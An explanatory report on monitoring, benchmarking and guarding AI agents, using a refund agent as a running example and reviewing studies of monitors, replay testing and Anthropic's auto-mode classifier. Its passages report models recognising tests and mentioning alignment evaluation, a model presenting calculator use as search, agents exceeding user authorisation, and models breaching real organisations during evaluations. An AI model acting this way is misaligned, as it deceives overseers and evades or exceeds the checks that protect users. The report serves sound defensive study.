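The higher SWE-Gym scores need caution because failed runs in that collection tend to be shorter, so a method can score well from length alone. After a quarter of the run, a model based on size and event counts, which assumed a straight-line relation between size and failure, scored 0.637. Adding information about how steps depended on each other raised this to 0.738. This gain is weak evidence that the structure of a run gives early warning, because it nearly disappeared when Zhao and colleagues allowed the relation to curve. Size and counts alone then scored 0.794, and the dependency information added only 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.020.

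With complete traces, the gain on SWE-Gym fell from +0.147 to −0.005 under the same change. On tau-bench, it stayed at about +0.045. Zhao and colleagues chose the curved model after seeing the first results and call the comparison exploratory. The comparison still shows that a team should try a good length-only model before using anything more complex.

Another problem with using these scores to judge a live monitor is that "a quarter of the run" means a quarter of its final length, which nobody knows until the run is over. The first quarter of a short run is also short, so the length of the trace given to the method hints at the length of the whole run. A live monitor that has seen 10 steps can't tell whether the agent is about to finish or has 30 more to go.

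Zhao and colleagues are equally cautious about their planted faults. To get examples with a known location, they edited recorded runs so that a step appeared to rely on an outdated version of a file, or lost its link to information it needed. They then set five conditions for treating such faults as evidence:

- the fault matches a documented kind of failure;
- a simple check can't find it from traces left by the editing;
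- edited and clean runs otherwise look alike;
- the labels don't depend on any detector;
- people confirm that the result is a real fault.

The SWE-Gym faults failed the second condition. Each edit broke a pattern that held in every clean run, and Zhao and colleagues found that checking for that break located all 188 faults and flagged none of the 188 clean runs. It is unsettled whether a second set, built from tau-bench, meets the first three conditions, and neither set has had the human check. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not count the three planted-fault rows in the table as evidence. Their configuration data had a similar leak. In one of its six sources, the tool that the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after it found all 510 excess permissions without a mistake. A team that plants errors in its own test sessions could be misled in the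 same way.

### Faults that announce themselves

Faults planted in a running system are easier to defend than faults added by editing a record. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in five running applications. They made tools fail or respond slowly, corrupted tool outputs, sent tasks to the wrong agent and let requests past a guardrail that should have stopped them. They then removed every marker of the interference and gave five AI models the telemetry, meaning the logged calls with their timing, status, inputs and outputs. The collection has 250 faulty runs, 25 for each of ten faults, and 25 normal ones.

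Overall, the models did poorly. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault as its first choice in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely by fault. The models listed the right fault among their top three in 23 to 25 of 25 runs when a tool returned an explicit error, but in at most one of 25 when a request got past the guardrail.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the important difference is whether the evidence can be interpreted directly or only by comparison with what should have happened. They tested this by giving the models a normal run of the same task to compare against. For Qwen3-14B, this raised recognition of oversized tool responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35, but it did not help with the bypassed guardrail. The log records that the request passed, as it does for any legitimate request, and only someone who knows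 the policy can tell that it should have been blocked. The refund agent's misreading of its policy is hard to spot for much the same reason.

An AI model can miss a visible sign of failure. Agents stuck in a loop made at least three identical calls, and the models' input included a count of repeats, yet DeepSeek-v4-pro listed a loop among its top three diagnoses in only 2 of 25 runs. A few lines of code could check the same count, but Zhang and colleagues left testing such rules to future work. The models were also given finished runs, so these results show how well they could read the evidence in a complete record, while a live monitor would have to find it sooner.

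### Failures that consist of stopping too early

The distinction between safety and liveness matters in practice. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for a step that put the goal out of reach in each of 596 failed tau-bench runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They replayed the agent's changes to the database and checked after each one whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible, so there was no forbidden action for a guard to block.

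That share depends heavily on the agent and the task. For the same small model, it was 36% in the airline tasks and 2% in the retail tasks. For the stronger GPT-4.1 on tau²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark, it was 63% of 60 retail failures and 87% of 199 telecom failures. A team can't tell whether most of its agent's failures will be omissions or harmful actions without looking at its own traces.

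Detecting the omissions was difficult even after the run. Naagarajan and Streif used a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to judge whether each run had succeeded, and it classified 99% of them as failures. Ranking the runs by the judge's confidence in that verdict gave a ROC-AUC of 0.433, no better than chance. They point out that success depends on the final state of the database, and that a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. They tested only one judge with one prompt, but they also cite a study in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65 on tau²-bench.

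Counting steps scored 0.716. Transcript length, a similar measure, scored 0.740 on the airline tasks, where failed runs were longer, and 0.456 on the retail tasks, where they were slightly shorter. Failures in SWE-Gym were also short. An alarm that treats either long runs or short runs as likely failures is therefore not safe to carry over from one agent to another.

Naagarajan and Streif got a better result, 0.787, using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They measured how far each run's activations were from those in successful runs. This result fell to 0.679 after they corrected for transcript length. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies using another company's model usually don't have. If 1% of runs failed and the false-positive rate were 10%, only 6% of the method's alerts would be correct, so they recommend using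 the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

### Evidence that isn't in the trace

Some failures don't show up in the agent's trace because the trace is out of date. If an employee refunds an order just after the agent has read it, the trace still shows the order as unrefunded, so a second payment looks correct. However capable it is, a monitor that reads only the trace will miss this failure, the refund agent's fourth type, but one that rereads the order at the moment of payment can easily catch it.

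Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared ways of making that second check. They tested 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting jobs and deleting files, on a real database, and changed the data after the agent read it but before it acted. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. 45.5% of the scripted actions were unsafe when there was no check, or when the data could change between the check and the write. Guards that checked and wrote in one operation let through none of the unsafe actions that the test covered.

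The guards differed in how they treated harmless changes. One blocked the action if the record's version number had changed for any reason, and stopped 80% of the actions that were still safe. Another tested only the facts that mattered for safety, and stopped none of the safe actions. For the refund agent, a version check would hold a payment because someone had added a delivery note to the order. A check of the relevant facts would test only whether the item is still unrefunded and eligible.

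The more selective guard works only if the team has thought of the right facts. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards outside the conditions they had declared, and the guard missed all five. The version check needs a reliable record of which version the agent read. When it took the version number from the agent instead of the system's own log, it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, because some models wrote down a different number from the one they had read. The agents' stated confidence didn't help much either. Its ROC-AUC for telling safe actions from unsafe ones ranged from 0.40 to 0.57 across the models, all of which were fairly small.

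### Which of the refund agent's failures have a live sign

A usable live sign requires a rule that someone can write down in advance and facts that the monitor can read before the action takes effect. Applied to the shop's register, this gives the following results:

| Failure type | Live sign before the harm? | What the monitor has to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund above the limit without approval | Yes | Refund call, approval records, earlier refunds on the order |
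| 2. Wrong decision from misread policy | No reliable one | A reference answer, which production lacks |
| 3. Repeated tool calls without progress | Yes, after some delay | Calls and results so far |
| 4. Acting on an order status that has since changed | Yes, but outside the trace | The order itself, at the moment of payment |
| 5. Disclosing another customer's data | For recognisable details | Email text, customer's identity, other customers' records |
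| 6. Slow loss of accuracy after a format change | For the change, not for each wrong decision | Tool outputs and the expected format |
| 7. Unequal treatment of like customers | No | Many comparable sessions |

The sixth type is easier to recognise at runtime than its description in the register suggests. The individual errors are hard to see, but the change in date format that causes them is visible in the first tool response that uses the new format. If the team has written down the expected format, code can flag that response before the agent uses it. This check would miss a change that keeps the format but alters the meaning, such as a switch from the delivery date to the dispatch date.

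For the second type, a guard can at least catch the cases where checking the policy only requires reading a database field. If the shop never refunds gift cards and the order record identifies them, a refund for a gift card is an ordinary rule violation. The team could put such cases in a separate row. The remaining decisions call for judgment, such as whether a grinder that jammed on first use counts as faulty or used.

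## Whether a failure can be reproduced and counted before release

When the refund agent misreads policy, nothing at runtime reliably reveals the mistake, but the shop can check for such mistakes before release by writing difficult requests and asking someone who knows the policy to supply the correct answers. The second test for assigning a failure type to benchmarks or monitoring is whether an offline benchmark can provoke the failure under realistic conditions, grade it reliably, and run enough trials to estimate its rate.

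### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of sessions, and no session affects another. The chance that n sessions in a row contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a team needs so many clean runs that an agent with rate p would produce them at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

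| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures a month at that rate in 50,000 sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5 |

For low rates, n is close to 3/p, which is the 3/n rule from the failure register, rearranged. A team that plans to tolerate one failure needs more runs, about 4.7/p, or roughly 4,700 to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

A benchmark of 500 trials has only a 4.9% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Live traffic would produce about five such failures a month, and the chance of a month without any would be below 1%. But these failures would affect real customers, and the shop would count only the ones it recognised.

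A grader that misses failures increases the number of runs needed. If it catches only 80% of failures, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 373 clean runs instead of 299. As with a monitor, false alarms can also far outnumber rare failures. With a 1% false-positive rate, 29,956 runs would produce about 300 false alarms and about three real cases of a 1-in-10,000 failure.

Errors in a benchmark's tasks can make its failure count wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the customer-service benchmark tau-bench but kept 26 of its 50 original airline tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Agents scored considerably better on those 26 tasks than on the full set. Running the full set more times would not have corrected the difference, because every run repeats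 the same errors.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every run as an independent trial. Suppose the shop gets 500 clean runs by running 50 requests ten times each. If failures depend entirely on the request, the shop has only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.6%. Five hundred requests that one employee wrote from the same template are not fully independent either.

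The test requests must also resemble real ones, even in their wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often five small open models would answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. They had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion, but for the worst rewording it was 1.5 in 1,000. This case is extreme, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that Angell and colleagues call a single request's estimate a poor proxy for behaviour in use.

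The failure rate must stay the same too. A new model, a new prompt, a change to a tool or a fix for a failure found in testing can alter it, so earlier runs without a failure become weaker evidence. The assumption is weakest for attacks, because attackers repeat the ones that succeed.

### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Aviation engineers faced the problem of failures too rare to count before release long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed to fail in one of a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing, so testing a single copy until its first failure would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

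Fixing bugs during testing doesn't lower the failure rate fast enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate fell with each repair and extrapolated the trend to the required rate. Reaching that rate would have taken 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical software usually lacks a rigorous demonstration of its dependability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

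Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet the same target. The refund agent partly fits this exception. The shop can run many test sessions at once, and it wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, not one in a billion. Money is therefore the main constraint on running 29,956 sessions. Butler and Finelli also note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Code can check 29,956 refunds against a $200 limit in seconds, but reading 29,956 policy decisions could take several employees months.

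### Choosing trials that are more likely to fail

A team that knows what triggers a failure can test for it with far fewer runs. A random sample of 500 sessions has only an 18% chance of including any of the shop's 20 unapproved refunds above the limit. But suppose only 1,000 of the month's 50,000 sessions involve a refund above $200, so the failure rate among those is 2%. A benchmark of 500 such requests would produce about ten failures, and 149 clean runs would be enough to rule out a 2% rate. The overall failure rate is the rate among these requests multiplied by their share of traffic.

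In adversarial search, people or programs deliberately look for inputs that make the agent fail. This can find failures in hours that random trials would not find in years, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and it can miss ones that do occur by looking in the wrong place or stopping at a mediocre result.

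Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to estimate the risk of rare failures from a relatively small set of ordinary trials. Their method relies on differences in risk among requests that all pass a single trial. For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, p is 0.1%, but a single trial would probably record the request as safe.

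They then convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look only at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these should follow a straight line:

ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so they can estimate from 1,000 requests how risky the worst request in 100,000 would be.

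They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for setting a refund budget, but it may be enough to show that a failure will appear within a month.

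The forecasts depend on test requests coming from the same distribution as real ones, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that assumption fails. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. For efficiency, in most experiments they used the model's output probabilities to calculate the probability of a particular answer or keyword, instead of counting every harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues address this cost with importance sampling. They alter the model internally so that harmful answers become common, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

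estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P_original(xᵢ) / P_altered(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares how likely the two models were to produce that answer. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory on 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, which worked well. This extends the 2025 work but doesn't replicate it, because they used different models and estimated each probability differently.

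Neither method is ready for the refund agent. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which a shop using another company's model usually lacks. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single answers without tools. The 2025 method could work just by repeating requests, but running 1,000 requests 100 times each would take 100,000 sessions, more than three times the number needed to rule out a 1-in-10,000 failure directly. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on requests unlikely to be among the worst.

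### Passing once and passing every time

Repeating a test also matters for common failures, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. If an agent has a 90% chance of handling a request correctly and its runs are independent, it has a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row (0.9⁸). The metric pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k runs.

An average success rate of 90% is not enough to calculate pass^8. An agent that always solves 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten has a pass^8 of 90%, while an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass^8 of 43%. The first agent is easier to manage because the team can find the ten tasks it fails and assign them to employees.

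Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency:

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. The agent that always fails the same ten tasks scores 1, and the one with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, given enough runs. Rabanser and colleagues used only five runs per task. With that few, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the measure scores inconsistent agents somewhat too high.

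The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 tau-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Overall reliability, which also covers rewordings, tool faults and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved moderately across releases on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The most common rule violation on tau-bench was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke rules much less often.

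These results come from two benchmarks with one agent design each, so another design might do better. They might also be too favourable, because Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, and many deployed agents run with it on.

If an agent fails a task in one run out of ten, a team that runs the task once has a 90% chance of missing the failure. The team needs 29 runs of that task to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Those repeat runs add little to an estimate of the overall failure rate, so a team with a fixed number of runs should repeat the few tasks where an intermittent failure would do the most harm and use the remaining runs on different tasks.

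### Conditions that test suites tend to lack

Some failures won't appear in a benchmark however often a team runs it, because the benchmark lacks the conditions that cause them. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary software tests fit agents poorly because they assume that the environment is stable and that a team can establish correctness before release. Agents depend on changing data and outside services, and their behaviour can drift. Of the 262 papers reviewed, 105 dealt mainly with an agent's behaviour and only 14 with whether test results stay valid over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the research.

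Long runs give errors more chances to occur. If each tool call independently had a 0.1% chance of failing, a six-call session would have a 0.6% chance of at least one error, and a 200-call run would have an 18% chance. In practice, an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Short tests represent the refund agent's work fairly well, but they would reveal little about an agent that works for days or keeps memories between sessions.

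In a typical test database, only the agent changes the data, so the refund agent's fourth failure type, acting on an order status that has since changed, can't occur. To test for it, the team has to add a script that refunds the order just after the agent reads its status. The resulting failure rate applies only to sessions in which the status changes after the agent reads it, so the shop has to check its own logs for how often that happens.

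Test tools are also more dependable than real ones, but a team can make them fail on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into tool calls with 20% probability and, in separate runs, changed date formats, field names and field order. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring about the shop's sixth failure type, slow loss of accuracy after a format change. But the tests covered only a small selection of the changes that occur in real use, and a model can't tell from "04/03" alone whether a date is in April or March.

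### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it would with real customers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

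The clues that something was a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs in tests for cheating on tasks, 0.018% of real conversations, and none of the runs in tests of ability, such as coding and mathematics.

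The shop's benchmark is closer to a test of ability, so the risk that the agent deliberately behaves better during testing may be small. But made-up requests can still be easier than real ones. They may use complete sentences, raise one problem at a time and always give an order number that exists. The shop could mix its test requests with real ones and ask a model to pick out the tests. If the model succeeds nearly every time, the test requests need rewriting.

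### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues propose building the tests from recorded user conversations. They keep each conversation up to a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the unwanted behaviours in these replies, then counts them in real traffic after release to check the pre-release forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series.

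OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast from replayed conversations was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a behaviour's rate changed by at least that factor and both methods applied, replay correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. The replayed conversations were also hard to recognise as tests, since GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of them as tests, about the same as for real conversations.

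Assuming that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model takes much less work than replay, and it predicted about as well overall when Williams and colleagues compared the two for their GPT-5.4 forecasts. Replay was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was closer for 8. Teams most need to know about these changes, although they can't tell in advance which behaviours will change that much.

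The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 without those differences.

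Replay is harder for agents, because a new model may make a tool call that the old one never made, and the recording contains no result for it. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the missing results, using about 120,000 recorded runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only connections to real services.

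The shop's problem is simpler because it has only four tools, so it can restore a copy of its database to the state it was in when a session began. Replaying a month's 50,000 sessions would produce about five failures of a type that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, as many as in a month of live use, before any customer or the shop loses money. The shop would still have to invent the customer's answer whenever the new agent asks a question that wasn't in the original session, and nobody has written reference answers for those sessions.

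OpenAI's version of replay can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still recommends adversarial testing for those. Replay also requires past conversations, which a new shop doesn't have. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They tested this only for chat, so the result may not carry over to agents with tools.

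### Tests that do real harm

Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Williams and colleagues cite the same risk as a reason to keep unreleased models away from live systems, since the leak or damaging change that a test is meant to predict could happen during the test itself.

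For the refund agent, the test version of the payment tool should have no route to a real account, and the test version of the email tool should deliver nothing outside the company. A test for data leaks can use invented customers. The team shouldn't provoke failures that involve a tool it can't isolate in this way, even if those failures would be easy to grade and count.

### The refund agent's failures in a benchmark

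For each type in the shop's register, the answers depend on how well the team can recreate the cause:

| Failure type | Can a benchmark provoke it? | How to grade it | What the count can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund above the limit without approval | Yes, with requests above $200 | Code | Rate among large refunds |
| 2. Wrong decision from misread policy | Yes, with real or realistic complaints | Reference answers from a policy expert | Overall rate, from a few hundred requests |
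| 3. Repeated tool calls without progress | Partly, with slow or failing tools | Code | Rate for the faults tested |
| 4. Acting on an order status that has since changed | Yes, if a script changes the order mid-session | Code | Rate when a status changes |
| 5. Disclosing another customer's data | For known kinds of attack | Code that searches for invented customers' details | Success rate of those attacks |
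| 6. Slow loss of accuracy after a format change | For changes the team anticipates | Reference answers, before and after | Loss of accuracy for each change |
| 7. Unequal treatment of like customers | Yes, with paired requests | Comparison of the two decisions | Difference between groups, from hundreds of pairs or more |

The seventh type is easier to find in a benchmark than in live traffic, because the team can include two versions of the same complaint. The team should run each version several times, since an inconsistent agent sometimes gives different answers to identical requests.

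For the fifth type, 299 independent attacks that all failed would support a claim that fewer than 1% of similar attacks succeed. The team still couldn't use them to forecast how many customers' records will leak, because that depends on who attacks the shop and whether they find a method the team didn't try.

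## What a failure costs, and what a guard against it costs

A team that can recognise a failure at runtime and count it in a benchmark may still not know whether a guard against it is worth having. The third test for assigning a failure type therefore compares the harm from the failure with the drawbacks of guarding against it. A guard costs money to run, slows the agent down and sometimes blocks harmless actions. When a failure is rare, the harmless actions a guard blocks usually far outnumber the failures it stops.

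### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI names three factors that determine how much an agent needs real-time checks. Stakes are the seriousness of the possible consequences, reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure afterwards, and affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. Its examples include the following:

| Factor | Greater need for real-time checks | Less need |
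|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; effects on health or safety; changes to critical code | Scheduling; summarising; writing a CV |
| Reversibility | Payments; deleted or overwritten data; sent messages | Work in a test environment; actions that an outside service can undo under some conditions |
| Affordances | Free choice and combination of tools; memory across sessions; extended planning | Predefined tools and workflows; no lasting memory |

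The refund agent handles financial data, makes payments and sends email, so it ranks high on stakes and low on reversibility. Its affordances are mixed because it has only four tools and no memory between sessions, but it chooses which tool to use next itself.

These ratings describe the agent as a whole, but a team needs to rate each type of failure separately. Refunding $130 instead of $40 and refunding $5,000 by mistake are both irreversible, but the first costs the shop $90 and the second costs it $5,000. The agent's affordances matter more when deciding how many checks to use. Partnership on AI expects agents with greater affordances to have subtler failures that cascade more often. It recommends checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything.

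### When the response has to come

Partnership on AI gives no thresholds for its factors and does not tie them to particular responses. But stakes and reversibility together imply a deadline, the last moment at which someone can still prevent or undo the harm at an acceptable cost:

| Harm | When the response has to come | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and impossible to undo | Before the action | Emailing a customer someone else's data |
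| Small at each step but growing | During the run | Repeating the same call 40 times |
| Possible to undo for a limited time | After the run, within that time | Refusing a refund that the shop owes |
| Small in every case | In the next release | Explaining a decision clumsily |

A team can sometimes move the deadline. The shop could send its refunds in one batch each night, though customers would then wait up to a day for their money. A check that runs in the evening could then stop a wrong payment, and it could use the whole trace instead of just the first few calls.

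The deadline for a response can also fall before anyone can recognise the failure. An overpayment caused by misread policy has to be stopped before the payment, but no live signal reliably reveals it. For such failures, the shop can limit what the agent is able to do, for example by sending refunds above $50 to an employee. The drawback is that employees then handle many refunds that the agent would have decided correctly.

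### Why most alarms about a rare failure are false

Suppose the refund agent makes a particular mistake in one of every 10,000 tool calls, or 30 times in a month of 300,000 calls. Suppose also that the shop's guard has 83% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate, the rates that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports for a guard on the company's coding agent. The guard would stop about 25 of the 30 mistakes and block about 1,200 harmless calls, for a precision of 2%.

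The false-positive rate is low, but it applies to 9,999 harmless calls for every mistake. With p as the share of calls that are mistakes, r as recall and f as the false-positive rate:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Better recall would hardly change the result, since a guard that caught all 30 mistakes would still have a precision of only 2.4%. Half of the guard's alarms would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about one in 12,000 harmless calls, or if the mistake occurred in about one call in 200.

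A precision of 2% may still be acceptable. The shop gets about 48 false alarms for each mistake it stops, which is worthwhile if the mistake costs thousands of dollars and a false alarm costs a few cents.

### Putting a price on a guard

A simple expected-value calculation makes this comparison:

net benefit = N·p·r·L − N·(1 − p)·f·c − N·k

The symbols are:

- N, the number of calls the guard checks in a month;
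- p, the raw failure rate per call;
- r, the guard's recall;
- L, the average loss when the failure takes effect;
- f, the guard's false-positive rate;
- c, the cost of one false alarm;
- k, the cost of checking one call.

Let L be $400, c be $2 and k be $0.002. Two dollars pays for about five minutes of work by an employee who costs the shop $24 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Dollars a month |
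|---|---|---:|
| Losses prevented | 300,000 × 0.0001 × 0.83 × $400 | 9,960 |
| False alarms | 300,000 × 0.9999 × 0.004 × $2 | −2,400 |
| Running the guard | 300,000 × $0.002 | −600 |
| Net benefit | | 6,960 |

Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for L gives the loss at which the guard breaks even:

L = ((1 − p)·f·c + k) / (p·r) ≈ $120

This figure is useful when a failure has no obvious price. The shop may not know how much money it loses by disclosing one customer's data to another, but it can probably decide whether preventing one disclosure is worth more than $120.

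The guard loses money if false alarms cost more than about $7.80 each. A customer who gives up while waiting for an employee's approval could easily cost the shop that much.

Checking fewer calls can help more than improving the guard. Suppose the mistake can happen only when the agent issues a refund, which it does 50,000 times a month. If the guard checks only those calls, it still stops 25 mistakes but blocks only 200 harmless calls. Precision rises to 11%, the monthly cost falls from $3,000 to $500, and the break-even loss drops to about $20. This assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 0.4%, but it would probably rise, because the guard would no longer check calls that are easy to classify as harmless, such as order lookups.

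The formula leaves out the cost of building the guard. It also uses an average loss, although a shop might reasonably pay more than the average to avoid a rare loss that would bankrupt it. L should include only losses that nobody could recover afterwards. If a nightly check would have recovered half the money anyway, L should include only the other half.

For attacks, the formula needs a range of values for p, because one successful attack can lead to hundreds more. In the example, the guard pays for itself if the agent attempts the failure at least nine times a month.

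### What Anthropic measured for its own guard

The 83% and 0.4% come from Claude Code, an agent that runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, an AI classifier makes many of these decisions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

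The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. It misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. The second rechecks the flagged actions, reasoning before it decides. This cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

The shop can use its formula to check whether the second stage is worth adding. Each month, the stage would let through about three more mistakes, costing roughly $1,250, but prevent about 24,300 false alarms, which would have cost $48,600.

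Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but it measured the 17% miss rate on only 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% (by Wilson's method). Over that range, the shop's guard would be worth between about $5,400 and $7,900 a month, so it would still pay for itself.

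Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those than of the 52. This gap may matter more than the set's small size.

### Comparing the guard with human approval

A guard that misses 17% of dangerous actions could still do better than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through, the text of a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one request. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

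The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester rejected one that auto mode had allowed. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. The published comparison doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked. Even so, the gap is very large, and real users don't seem much more careful, since they now approve 97% of requests in Claude Code.

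Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

In both publications, Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. In the earlier one, it acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

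### An independent test with a much higher miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine infrastructure work, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. To make the limits of the user's permission hard to judge, they placed items that the agent was allowed to change next to similar ones that it had to leave alone. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered.

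The agent, which used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe | 22 | 89 | 111 |

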